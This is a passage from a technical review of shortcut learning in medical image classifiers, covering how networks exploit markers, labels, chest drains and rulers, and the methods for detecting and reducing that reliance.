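In a 2021 study described in Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*, Paul Yi and colleagues examined text within a single institution's images more directly. They used 40,561 radiographs of shoulders, arms and hands from Stanford's MURA collection, and trained three DenseNet-121 networks to separate normal from abnormal images. The networks were given, respectively, the original images, images with a black box over each label (side markers, technologists' initials, or both), and the labels alone, with the anatomy removed.

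| Input | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original images | 0.844 |
| Labels covered | 0.857 |
| Labels alone | 0.638 |

The bottom row shows that the labels in this collection carry information about the diagnosis, but it doesn't show that a network given the whole image uses that information.

A radiologist also read 500 heat maps for each network. The maps emphasized the labels in 89% of cases for the network given the original images, and bones and other anatomy in 91% for the network given images with the labels covered. The first network's AUC of 0.844 is far above the 0.638 available from labels alone, so most of its performance must have come from the anatomy. Its heat maps apparently exaggerated how much the labels mattered, or at least didn't measure it.

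Covering the labels improved the AUC by only 0.013, though the gain was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02). A large gain was unlikely because the test images came from the same collection as the training images. The labels predicted the diagnosis in both sets, so covering them removed a useful cue. If the labels and the anatomy gave independent information, and the scores in each group followed a bell curve, a network that combined them ideally would have reached an AUC of about 0.87. The network trained on the original images scored below that, and slightly below the network trained without labels. Perhaps it learned less about the bones because the labels were there, or perhaps the labels mostly gave the same information as the bones.

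It would be more informative to test the first network at a hospital with different labels, where it might lose more than 0.013, or on covered images without retraining it. The three conditions include neither test, so it remains unclear how far the network's answers depended on the labels. The black boxes could also have preserved part of the cue, like the black rectangles over moles.

Yi and colleagues could not tell what about the labels predicted an abnormal image, as they acknowledge in the journal's announcement, *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels* (Innovations Report). Initials might point to a technologist who mostly worked in the emergency department, where fractures are more common. One room might use its own style of marker, or a second marker might appear mainly on repeat images. All of these patterns would reflect workflow at one institution.

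### COVID-19 and two sources of images

In the first year of the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive images from one source and negative images from another. Anything that distinguished the sources then matched the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021) rebuilt classifiers of this kind to see what they learned.

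Their first dataset was assembled in the usual way, with 408 COVID-19 images collected from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The second looked safer because all of its images came from the Valencia region of Spain. It had 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative ones from a single hospital. The researchers trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

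DeGrave and colleagues report that the AUC fell from 0.992 internally to 0.76 on the other dataset in one direction of the experiment, and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the reverse direction. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, describes this as accuracy falling by half. That roughly matches the drop in the AUC's margin over the chance level of 0.5, which was about 47% and 60%, but not the drop in the AUC itself.

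The researchers tested several explanations other than shortcuts for the drop in performance at new hospitals. The drop was similar for simpler networks, which might have been less prone to learning incidental detail, and for networks trained to predict only COVID-19 instead of many diseases at once. It also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. They checked this because images in publications might show more obvious disease than images of everyone with a positive laboratory test.

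The researchers then looked for the shortcuts. Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows, image corners, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. For a broader view, the researchers trained generative networks to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative, with the condition that converting an image and then converting it back should restore the original. These networks changed the density of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also frequently added or removed side markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

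To test the side markers separately, the researchers swapped them between one positive and one negative image, then compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. They measured the output in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of disease and the probability of no disease, so 0 means a 50% probability of disease.

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
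|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image given the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.7% |
| Negative image given the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | about 1 in a million | just under 50% |
| Another negative image, shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | about 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |

The marker alone raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from near zero to about 50% for a patient without the disease. According to the reported *p*-value, only 4 of the 1,000 random patches raised the score more. In the positive image, the marker lowered the score more than any random patch did, but the predicted probability of disease was still almost 99%. The classifier evidently also relied on other features of that image, which may or may not have been in the lungs.

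This is direct evidence of reliance because only the marker changed. Neither Zech nor Yi and their colleagues provide evidence of this kind. However, the detailed figures describe only one pair of images, so they can't show how often a swapped marker would change a diagnosis. Moving the shoulders also had a large effect, which fits a difference in how patients were positioned in the two sources, and erasing every letter would not have removed that cue.

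DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They argue that half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals, and that some of the rest could also have come from shortcuts. Networks trained to recognize a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back, kept AUCs of at least 0.949 on the other dataset. The conclusion is reasonable, but it is an inference, because the researchers didn't measure how much of the remaining performance came from such cues.

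Classifiers' reliance on markers has also been reported since the pandemic. *Chest Disease Detection In X-Ray Images Using Deep Learning Classification Method* (2025) presents heat maps in which areas outside the lungs were key to the classification, and concludes that its models were using markers to identify some classes. It leaves removing the markers to future work, so the size of the effect is unknown.

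### Hospital, workflow and patient

A hospital's token, unlike ink on a mole, indicates only the hospital's disease rate, so it can't help a classifier rank two patients scanned there. Reporting the AUC separately for each hospital is a simple and effective check. It would have given Zech and colleagues AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733 for the two hospitals instead of 0.931 overall. This check was impossible in the usual COVID-19 datasets because the patients from each source either all had COVID-19 or all didn't.

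Like a chest drain, a "portable" label varies between patients in the same hospital and reflects how ill they are, and this is probably true in most hospitals. Zech and colleagues warn that a network relying on such cues could pass tests at other hospitals and still be of limited clinical use, because the staff who ordered a bedside radiograph already know that the patient is very ill. Technologists' initials can also help separate patients within a hospital, but they are not informative at other hospitals.

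In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every institution in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. That would rule out a perfect match between source and diagnosis, but it isn't sufficient. The NIH and Mount Sinai each contributed both kinds of patient, and the hospital an image came from still predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. Pneumonia rates also have to be similar across hospitals, as they were in the cohort with 5% at each. Even then, a "portable" label could be associated with pneumonia within every hospital.

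## How can one show that a classifier relies on an artifact?

Methods for showing that a classifier relies on an artifact differ mainly in how much else changes along with the artifact. When researchers add or remove the artifact in a single image, almost nothing else changes, so there are few other explanations for a change in the classifier's output. When they compare groups of patients, the disease itself may also differ between the groups. Heat maps and analyses of a network's internal features usually leave the artifact unchanged, so they are more useful for choosing what to test than for proving reliance.

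### Changing the artifact on the same image

One can make a copy of an image that differs only in the artifact, run both versions through the unchanged classifier, and measure how much the score changes. Over many images, this gives the average change in score and the number of diagnoses that change. As with the paired photographs of inked moles, the patient and disease are the same in both versions, so any difference in output must come from the edit. The result applies only to the classifier and kind of artifact tested.

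This method fails when the edit changes something besides the artifact. Software that removes a drain must fill in the lung behind it, and it may leave a blurred strip or a faint edge. If the score then drops, the classifier may be responding to those traces. Repainting an area without the artifact, as Nauta and colleagues did with skin images, is a useful control because it should barely change the score.

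Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, built such a control into their selection of test cases. They studied models that answer written questions about chest radiographs, such as whether an image shows a particular finding, and kept a case only if it passed three checks:

1. The model answered the original question correctly.
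2. Its answer flipped after an image editor repainted the area that experts had marked, so that the finding was gone.
3. Its answer stayed the same after the editor repainted the rest of the image.

Xiong and colleagues edited signs of disease, but the same checks would work for a drain or a token. The third check, repainting the background, needs some care. If it changes the model's answer, the model may be sensitive to any editing, or it may rely on something in the background, such as a marker in the corner. Xiong and colleagues wanted only cases in which the marked area mattered, so they could discard both kinds of case. An auditor looking for shortcuts would want to keep the second kind, and could separate the two by repainting small background areas one at a time.

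More realistic edits are probably worth the effort. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) studies heat maps computed by comparing an image with an edited version of it. The maps were generally better when the edit was more realistic, with one exception among the chest X-ray results. They got steadily worse as the researchers added noise to the edited version. The realism scores are approximations because the researchers had no true "after" image to compare with.

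### Comparing patients with and without the artifact

Subgroup evaluation uses unedited test images. Each image needs a label for the artifact and one for the diagnosis, which gives four groups. The developer then reports sensitivity and specificity separately for images with and without the artifact. A difference in either measure shows that the classifier's performance depends on the artifact or on something correlated with it.

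Severity is the usual alternative explanation, as in the audit of pneumothorax cases with and without drains. A network that ignores drains can still have a large gap in sensitivity between the two groups. Suppose it detects 95% of large pneumothoraces and 70% of small ones, and that 80% of drained cases are large but only 30% of undrained cases are. Its sensitivity is then 90% with a drain (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70) and 77.5% without (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.70). Comparing drained and undrained cases within each size group would remove the gap, but someone would have to measure the pneumothorax on every image.

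One can also define subgroups by properties that nobody could outline on an image. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), all at the vendor AZmed, grouped radiographs by how their detail is distributed between coarse and fine patterns. They used a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, and averaged the strength of the waves at each level of fineness to get a profile of each image. A sharp or noisy image has a larger share of fine detail than a smooth one. They then clustered images with similar profiles and measured, within each cluster, the AUC of a DenseNet-121 trained on CheXpert.

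The AUC varied more between these clusters than between random groups with the same sizes and share of diseased patients, sometimes almost twice as much. The random groups are a good control for chance, but they don't show that the network uses fine detail to make a diagnosis. Images with similar profiles may come from the same scanner, and so from the same wards and kinds of patients. In the main test, Halimi and colleagues pooled images from four collections, so the clusters could partly reflect which hospital the images came from. They also found weak clusters within single collections, but a cluster could contain as few as ten images, and an AUC from ten images is very uncertain.

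### Hiding the organ, or everything else

A region-erasure test removes the part of the image that a doctor would examine and measures how well a network classifies what remains. It doesn't require suspecting a particular artifact. Training a new network on the erased images, as in the tests with hidden moles, shows only whether the surroundings contain usable information. Running an existing network on erased images shows whether that particular network can still separate the ill from the healthy.

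In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) made five versions of each of 93,203 frontal chest radiographs from PadChest, a Spanish collection: the complete image, the image without the lungs, the lungs alone, and the two masked versions again with a rectangle around the lungs instead of their precise outline. They trained a DenseNet-121 on each version and tested every network on all five. They repeated the experiment with 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye from the Chákṣu collection, where the diagnosis was glaucoma and the region of interest was the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

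| Task | Trained on | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | Complete images | Lungs removed | 0.86 |
| Pleural effusion | Complete images | Lungs only | 0.47 |
| Pleural effusion | Complete images | Rectangle around lungs only | 0.91 |
| Glaucoma | Complete images | Complete images | 0.68 |
| Glaucoma | Disc only | Disc only | 0.78 |
| Glaucoma | Disc removed | Disc removed | 0.58 |
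| Glaucoma | Rectangle around disc removed | Rectangle around disc removed | 0.44 |

In the top two rows, the network did well without the lungs and no better than chance with only the lungs, but this may not be due to an artifact. A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. An outline of the visible lung can leave much of that fluid outside, so removing the lungs may have left the disease in the picture. The AUC of 0.91 for the rectangle fits this explanation, because a rectangle includes the space around the lungs. Sourget and colleagues also suspect that the network used something at the border of the lungs or between them.

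The score of 0.47 may also partly reflect how much the images differed from those the network was trained on. Sourget and colleagues compared the network's internal features for complete and masked versions of the same radiograph, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the features point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.90 with the lungs removed but only 0.76 with the lungs alone. Networks trained on images of the lungs alone reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion when tested on such images, so the lungs did contain useful evidence.

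Networks trained and tested on images without the whole rectangle give better evidence of a shortcut. They still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia, although little remained in the images except the neck, shoulders, upper abdomen and margins, where any printed text and many tubes would lie. But the mask itself may have helped, as with the black rectangles over moles. An enlarged heart changes the inner edge of the left lung's outline, and fluid that hides the base of a lung could shorten even a rectangular mask.

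They also checked whether a person could diagnose the masked images. A radiology resident with five years of experience read 75 images, three for each combination of five conditions and five versions. In the images without the lungs or the rectangle around them, the resident found only 2 of the 35 conditions present. Both were in images masked with the precise outline, and one was an enlarged heart, which the mask had left visible. This supports the view that the networks used something a radiologist wouldn't consider evidence. The test was small, though, and its only reader had no training on masked images, while the networks had trained on tens of thousands. The resident also found some complete images hard to judge, partly because the resident wasn't told whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back or back to front.

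Testing on images from another hospital did not show whether the networks trained without the lungs relied on cues found only in PadChest. On complete images from NIH-CXR14, their AUCs were between 0.51 and 0.63 across the five conditions, which is consistent with such cues. But networks trained on the lungs alone did little better, at 0.51 to 0.67. Neither group had been trained on complete images, so the low AUCs could come from the change of hospital, the change from masked to complete images, or both.

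The eye results look much more reassuring, since performance was poor once the disc was removed. But Sourget and colleagues found a possible shortcut inside the region of interest. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the ratio between the disc and the hollow at its center, while the size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. When the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc in only one diagnostic group, the AUC of the network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. Enlarging the area also reveals a rim of surrounding tissue, so the network may not have relied on size itself. Either way, erasing the disc could not have exposed this problem, because the correct evidence and the misleading cue are in the same place.

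### What a heat map can and cannot show

An attribution map should be used to suggest which image features to edit. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides an image into patches, hides different combinations of them, and divides the resulting change in output fairly among the patches. For enlarged hearts in PadChest, SHAP highlighted pacemakers as well as the heart. In images with the lungs removed, it highlighted areas at the edge of the picture with no apparent relevance.

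In the eye photographs, the maps also highlighted the optic disc, where a doctor would look. They could not show whether the network used the disc's size or its cup-to-disc ratio, because a map gives only a location and several features can share one. Another highlighted area was the outer boundary of the eye, which looks different in images from each of the three cameras and includes text in images from one of them. A cue spread over the whole image, such as scanner noise, may not appear on the map as anything recognizable.

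Attribution methods can also highlight the wrong location. Xiong and colleagues tested 11 of them on the 3,940 cases that had passed their three checks, where they already knew that the marked area had changed the model's answer. They drew a box around the area each method highlighted and measured its overlap with the experts' box, where 100% means that the two are identical. In the tests with direct yes-or-no answers, the best existing method on each of three collections scored 39%, 23% and 14%. The 39% and 23% came from a method that covered at least 99.9% of the experts' box, apparently by marking nearly the whole image, so these scores overstate how well it located the area.

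The paper's own method, MedFocus, scored 54%, 33% and 15%. It blacks out one anatomical region at a time and records how much less likely the original answer becomes, so it is closer to editing the image than to an ordinary heat map. It tests a list of 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart. The list doesn't include a token in the corner, so MedFocus couldn't identify one unless it were added.

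These figures come from models that combine images and language, and ordinary classifiers seem to do better. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) compared maps with areas that experts had marked on 643 chest radiographs. The maps from two ordinary X-ray classifiers matched the marked areas more specifically than those from any of the vision-language models. For the vision-language models, the paper also compared attention maps, which show how heavily a model weights each part of the image internally, with maps made by covering one patch at a time and measuring the effect. For three versions of MedGemma, a medical model, the rank correlation between the two maps was between −0.17 and −0.05, where 1 would mean the same order of importance. Patches that received more attention tended, if anything, to affect the answer slightly less.

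The visual prominence of artifacts is a further difficulty. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attribution methods may highlight structures because they are prominent, whether or not they are informative. It warns that artificial lesions added to medical images may make the methods look more accurate than they are. Metal tokens and surgical ink are among the most prominent features in these images. Prominence might also explain why heat maps for arm and hand radiographs emphasized printed labels far more than the classifier's performance seemed to justify.

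### OSCAR: comparing maps from three networks

OSCAR's comparison of three networks can give more reliable evidence than single heat maps, because it combines the maps over a whole test set. Achara and colleagues tested it on chest radiographs, where the diagnosis was pleural effusion and the possible shortcut was the patient's sex. The procedure was as follows:

1. They trained the network to be audited on 10,000 images in which sex almost determined the diagnosis: 4,975 women with effusion, 4,975 men without it, and 25 images of each opposite combination.
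2. They trained a reference network to diagnose effusion from a balanced set, with 2,500 images of each combination, and a third network to predict sex from the same balanced set.
3. They ranked the regions of every test image using maps from Grad-CAM, which traces an output back to areas in a late layer, and took each region's median rank to get one profile per network.
4. They correlated the profiles, and estimated the role of chance by shuffling the regions 10,000 times.

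The main measure is the partial correlation, which compares the audited network with the sex network after controlling for the reference network. Achara and colleagues also computed a plain correlation, which may be high just because both networks give more weight to the middle of the image, and a deviation-based correlation, which adjusts only the audited network's profile. The partial correlation changed most clearly when they varied the strength of the shortcut.

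For ResNet50 networks, the partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 on chest radiographs, 0.89 on brain scans, and 0.96 to 0.97 on face photographs, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the shortcut was gender. Achara and colleagues then added more images that broke the link, until such images made up 40% of the training set. The correlation fell below zero for the face photographs and toward zero for the radiographs. They think the reversal indicates a localized cue, because a network that stops using a few regions will rank them consistently lower. The contribution maps fit this interpretation. For faces, they concentrated on the lower half of the face at first and moved toward the hair as the link weakened, while for radiographs they stayed scattered.

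The scattered pattern is less conclusive. The researchers acknowledge that the reference network's profile may be blurred because effusions appear in different places. Another network, InceptionV3, also showed hints of a more localized cue in one corner of the same radiographs. Whether a shortcut looks diffuse may therefore depend on the network as well as the data.

Achara and colleagues also tested the regions by reducing their influence inside the trained network. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy for the combination of sex and diagnosis on which the network performs worst. For faces, this accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8% with ResNet50, while weakening randomly relocated regions left it at 21.1% on average. This is fairly strong evidence because the intervention had a control. For radiographs, accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3% with ResNet50 and fell slightly with InceptionV3.

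All these experiments concern sex or gender, so OSCAR's ability to find a device or printed text is untested. The method requires aligned images, so it should work better for a hospital tag that always sits in the same corner than for a ruler whose position varies.

### Reading the network's internal features

A probe trained on a network's internal features can succeed even when the diagnosis doesn't depend on the information it finds. For example, Achara and colleagues found that a probe could predict sex from the balanced network's features (AUC 0.909) almost as well as from the audited ResNet50's (AUC 0.924). Yet the balanced network had a much higher worst-group accuracy.

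A probe also needs labels for the artifact, so someone has to suspect it beforehand. Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for artifacts without such labels. A network like RAD-DINO, which was pretrained on radiographs, divides an image into patches and describes each patch with 768 numbers. A single number usually helps describe many different things, so reading the numbers individually isn't very informative. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this description using a much longer list of features, only a few of which can be active at once.

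Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features. For each patch, it keeps the 64 strongest features, sets the rest to zero, and approximates the 768 numbers that describe the patch as *z* ≈ Σ *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ. Here *z* is the original description, *a*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, and *d*ᵢ is that feature's fixed pattern of 768 numbers. Training adjusts the patterns to make the approximation as close as possible. Because only about 0.5% of the features can be active at once, each one tends to specialize in something a person can recognize, such as a tube crossing the lung.

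The researchers built a deliberately difficult training set from CheXpert. It contained 576 patients with both a pneumothorax and a chest drain and 576 with neither, so the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly. They kept the 120 features that best separated the two groups and used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to judge each one. For each feature, the model received the five radiographs that activated it most, with the active patches highlighted, and returned a short description and a score from 0 to 10.

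Fel and colleagues tried two sets of instructions. In the first, they explained that every pneumothorax case had a drain and asked how specifically a feature marked a tube or line. With these instructions, 24 features scored at least 8. In the second, they didn't mention drains and asked only whether a feature marked something that wasn't evidence of pneumothorax. With these, 38 features scored at least 8, including 18 of those 24. The 38 included features that marked drains, ECG leads, burned-in text with side markers, and the black strip at the bottom edge of an image.

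To check these judgments, the researchers compared them with drain labels. They took 600 other radiographs, balanced for pneumothorax and drains, and calculated the average difference in RAD-DINO's description between images with and without a drain. This gave a "drain direction" of length 1. They then sorted the same images using only the features the language model had selected, and derived eight directions from the contrast between high-scoring and low-scoring images. The part of the drain direction lying in the space spanned by those eight had a length of 0.98 for both sets of instructions. Eight random directions in 768 dimensions would capture a length of about 0.10, but this comparison favors the method because radiographs vary much more in some directions than in others.

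The check supports the selection as a whole, but it doesn't show how many of the 38 individual judgments a radiologist would accept. The procedure also wasn't entirely free of drain labels, since the researchers used labels from an automatic detector to balance the 600 images and to choose settings on the validation set. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) describes a check on individual features in which a separate copy of a model receives the images and has to pick the right description from five, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. This tests whether a description fits the images, but a description can be accurate even if the judgment that the feature is spurious is wrong.

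To test whether a classifier uses the features, which the evidence above does not show, Fel and colleagues trained classifiers on RAD-DINO's descriptions and tested them on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. After ordinary training, accuracy in the worst group was 33.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the drain misled the classifier. Training on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 56.0%. Penalizing the classifier for responding to changes along the selected directions gave at least 56.0% in several configurations, and building those directions required no drain labels.

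This improvement is evidence that the original classifier relied on something in those directions, possibly including the text and borders as well as the drains. But the numbers are rough because the group has only 25 patients. Each patient counts for 4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval around 14 correct out of 25 runs from about 37% to 73%. The balanced classifier was also barely better than guessing in its worst group, so matching it is a modest achievement.

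### A protocol for one suspected artifact

A hospital or developer that already suspects a particular artifact can skip the search and start with the edits. The following steps require a few hundred images and someone who can reliably recognize the artifact.

1. **Define the question.** Write down the artifact, the diagnosis, the cutoff in clinical use, and how many changed diagnoses would be unacceptable. Do this before looking at any results.
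2. **Count.** Label a sample of local images for the artifact and the diagnosis, with two people working independently. Note how common the artifact is among ill and healthy patients.
3. **Add and remove.** Copy real examples of the artifact into images that lack it, in places where it would normally appear, and remove it from images that have it. Include ill and healthy patients in both sets. Where it is practical, as with ink or a ruler, photograph the patient twice instead.
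4. **Run a control.** Use the same software to edit an area of similar size elsewhere in each image.
5. **Compare.** Record the average change in score and the number of diagnoses that cross the cutoff in each direction, for the real edits and for the controls. A clearly larger effect from the real edits shows reliance. If none of 100 edited images changes diagnosis, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and 300 images would bring that limit down to 1%.
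6. **Check real patients.** Report sensitivity and specificity with and without the artifact, and compare cases of similar severity where possible. Look closely at healthy patients with the artifact and ill patients without it. If these groups do badly but the edits had no effect, the cause may be harder cases or another cue that accompanies the artifact, and a heat map can help to suggest which cue to edit next.
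7. **Repeat after every change.** A new version of the classifier, a different scanner or a new style of marker can alter the result.

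## Which remedies reduce reliance on a localized artifact?

A developer who finds that a classifier relies on a drain or a ruler can change the images, the balance of the training data, the supervision the network receives, or the trained network itself. These remedies differ in what the developer must know beforehand.

| What changes | Examples | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The image | Cropping, inpainting | An outline of the artifact, or an outline of the disease so that everything else can go |
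| The data balance | Repeating or collecting rare combinations | An artifact label on every training image, and some images that break the link |
| The supervision | Outlines of the disease, or penalties for using the artifact | Outlines of one or the other on many training images |
| The trained network | Removing the artifact from the internal features | Example images with and without the artifact |

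### Changing the image

Cropping takes the least effort because it needs no retraining. Cropping Winkler and colleagues' inked photographs reduced false alarms to below the level for unmarked skin. But cropping works only when the artifact is separate from the lesion. Painting the artifact out of the training images is less dependable, since the network may then perform poorly on images that contain one. Nauta and colleagues painted colored patches out of their training images, but adding a patch to malignant images still made the network miss many cancers.

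Another option is to show the network the artifact with the "wrong" diagnosis. Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024), in *MaskMedPaint*, made such images with a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. Their training set came from ISIC 2018 and was deliberately extreme: all 228 malignant lesions had a ruler, and none of the 811 benign ones did. They also had 100 unlabeled images in which the link was reversed. The method works as follows:

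1. Fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, on the training images, with the diagnosis named in the text prompt.
2. Cut the lesions out of the 100 unlabeled images, fill the holes with plausible skin, and teach the generator to produce backgrounds like these in response to a made-up word.
3. Protect the lesion in each training image with a mask, and have the generator repaint everything around it in the new style.
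4. Train the classifier on the original and repainted images together.

The repainting method requires an outline of every lesion, but no description or outline of the ruler. According to a separate ruler detector, the repainting added rulers to 39.3% of the benign images and removed them from 46.9% of the malignant ones.

The table gives the classifier's accuracy on 140 test images that followed the training link and 140 that reversed it. The last column is the mean of the two accuracies.

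| Training | Link as in training | Link reversed | All 280 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.930 | 0.146 | 0.538 |
| CutMix | 0.925 | 0.147 | 0.536 |
| Only the lesion visible | 0.671 | 0.385 | 0.528 |
| MaskMedPaint | 0.746 | 0.344 | 0.545 |
| Reference, trained on real images of both kinds | 0.628 | 0.742 | 0.685 |

MaskMedPaint reduced reliance on rulers, more than doubling accuracy on the reversed images to 0.344. That is still worse than guessing, and accuracy over all 280 images barely changed. The network made fewer errors on images where the ruler had been misleading and more on images where it had helped, but did not become noticeably better at recognizing melanoma. Hiding everything except the lesion did about as well, and the confidence intervals for the two methods overlap.

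When only the lesions were visible, accuracy differed by 0.286 between the two halves of the test. It should have been similar if the rulers were the only misleading cue and the mask hid all of them. Some rulers may have reached into the lesion outline. The images with rulers may also have differed in some other way, such as the camera used.

CutMix, which worked well on Boland and colleagues' painted squares, had no effect here. A ruler, like a drain, is often too long for a random rectangle to remove completely. The link between artifact and label was also perfect in this experiment, while Boland and colleagues' main figures come from a link of 95%. Either difference could explain the disagreement, but a remedy that works on squares may not work on rulers.

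Jin and colleagues recommend using real images instead of generated ones wherever possible. In a parallel test on bird photographs, where background correlated with species, adding 2,500 generated images helped about as much as adding 100 real ones. The method needs about 100 images from the new setting, because the generator tends to memorize them when there are only 10 to 20. A hospital with those 100 images might therefore do nearly as well if a doctor labeled them and they were added to the training set.

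### Balancing the data

Rebalancing gives more weight to training images with rare combinations of artifact and disease. Suppose that of 1,000 training images, 475 show both disease and a drain, 475 show neither, 25 show only disease, and 25 show only a drain. If the network sees each of the last 50 images 19 times as often as each of the others, all four groups carry equal weight and the drain no longer predicts the disease. If neither the drain nor the disease ever appears without the other, there are no such images to repeat, and someone has to collect or generate them.

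Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared rebalancing with several ways of changing the network, using a link of 95%, as in this example. In CheXpert, the diagnosis was pleural effusion and the misleading cue was the patient's sex. In retinal scans, the diagnosis was drusen, which are small deposits under the retina, and the cue was a filter that removed one band of fine detail. Neither medical test involved a localized artifact, so the results are indirect evidence about drains and ink.

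In feature disentanglement, the network divides its internal description of an image into two parts, *z*₁ for the diagnosis and *z*₂ for the cue. Training minimizes *L* = *L*_class + *λD*(*z*₁, *z*₂), where *L*_class measures errors in predicting the diagnosis and the cue, *D* measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other, and *λ* sets the weight of that dependence. If the cue is sex and *z*₁ carries information about it, *z*₁ will depend on *z*₂, and the penalty will rise. The researchers tried three versions of *D*, as well as adversarial training, which Bissoto and colleagues had used against skin artifacts.

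The first two numeric columns give the AUC when the test images reversed the link. The third gives how accurately a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the features meant for effusion, with 50% being chance. The last gives training time on the radiographs.

| Training | Effusion | Drusen | Sex read from effusion features | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
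| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |

Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with disentanglement works best. The results on retinal scans support this, but on the radiographs rebalancing alone produced practically all of the improvement. The difference between 0.84 and 0.85 is far smaller than the variation between training runs. Disentanglement removed more information about sex from the features, but this made no visible difference to the diagnosis. Developers may therefore not need to remove a cue from a classifier's features to stop the classifier from relying on it.

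The third version of *D*, maximum mean discrepancy, reached an AUC of only 0.49 on the reversed radiographs. The researchers suspect that it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler reason may be that, as they use it, the measure checks whether the two parts have the same distribution, and two parts with identical distributions could still fully determine each other.

Adversarial training also helped much less than rebalancing on the radiographs, which fits Bissoto and colleagues' disappointing results. None of the methods helped much when the link was weak. On handwritten digits, where the cue was stroke thickness, gains over ordinary training were clear only when the link was stronger than about 85%, but on the radiographs several methods helped at 70% to 85%.

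The best direct comparison of remedies for drains is an experiment by Fel and colleagues. Balancing the data and penalizing drain-related features worked about equally well, but the experiment had too few patients to rank the two.

The practical obstacle to rebalancing is getting accurate artifact labels. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients without a pneumothorax have a drain, and that an automatic detector finds 90% of real drains but also flags 10% of the patients who have none. It will flag 140 patients, of whom only 45 have a drain. Rebalancing then repeats these 140 patients many times, although about two-thirds of them have no drain, so the network trains on far fewer real counterexamples than the developer thinks. Keeping only the images with extreme detector scores, as in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, should reduce these errors but would probably exclude the least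 visible drains.

### Showing the network where the disease is

Annotators can also show the network where the disease is, rather than only labeling the whole image. For pneumothorax, they can outline the air, and they don't need to know which artifacts might mislead the network.

In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on 3,062 radiographs of patients lying on their backs at a Munich hospital. The set included 677 patients with a pneumothorax on one side, 83 with one on both sides, and 2,302 controls without one. Chest tubes were visible in 74.9% of the one-sided cases and 12.7% of the controls.

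The two main prototypes have similar designs. One module outlines the gap between the lung's outer membrane and the chest wall, and a second then scores the whole image. For training, supervised medical students and radiologists traced the gap, and expert radiologists verified the outlines.

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 112,120 | 75,067 |
| Pneumothorax images among them | 4,992 | 3,993 |
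| Share of those with an outline | 47% | 100% |
| Source of the images | One public collection | 42% public, 58% from various clinics |
| AUC, all one-sided cases | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| AUC, cases without a tube | 0.601 | 0.831 |
| AUC, cases with a tube | 0.767 | 0.892 |

The gap between cases with and without a tube shrank from 0.166 to 0.061 because cases without a tube improved most, which is what a useful remedy should achieve. For Algorithm 2, the gap was no longer statistically significant when the pneumothorax was wider than 1 cm.

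In this test set, cases with and without a tube were similar in size. Gaps under 1 cm made up 40.0% of the cases with a tube and 40.6% of those without, while gaps over 2 cm made up 28.0% and 32.4%. Size is therefore unlikely to explain Algorithm 1's poor results on undrained patients, whereas the earlier drain studies were open to the objection that undrained cases may be smaller and therefore harder. The undrained patients could still have differed in other ways.

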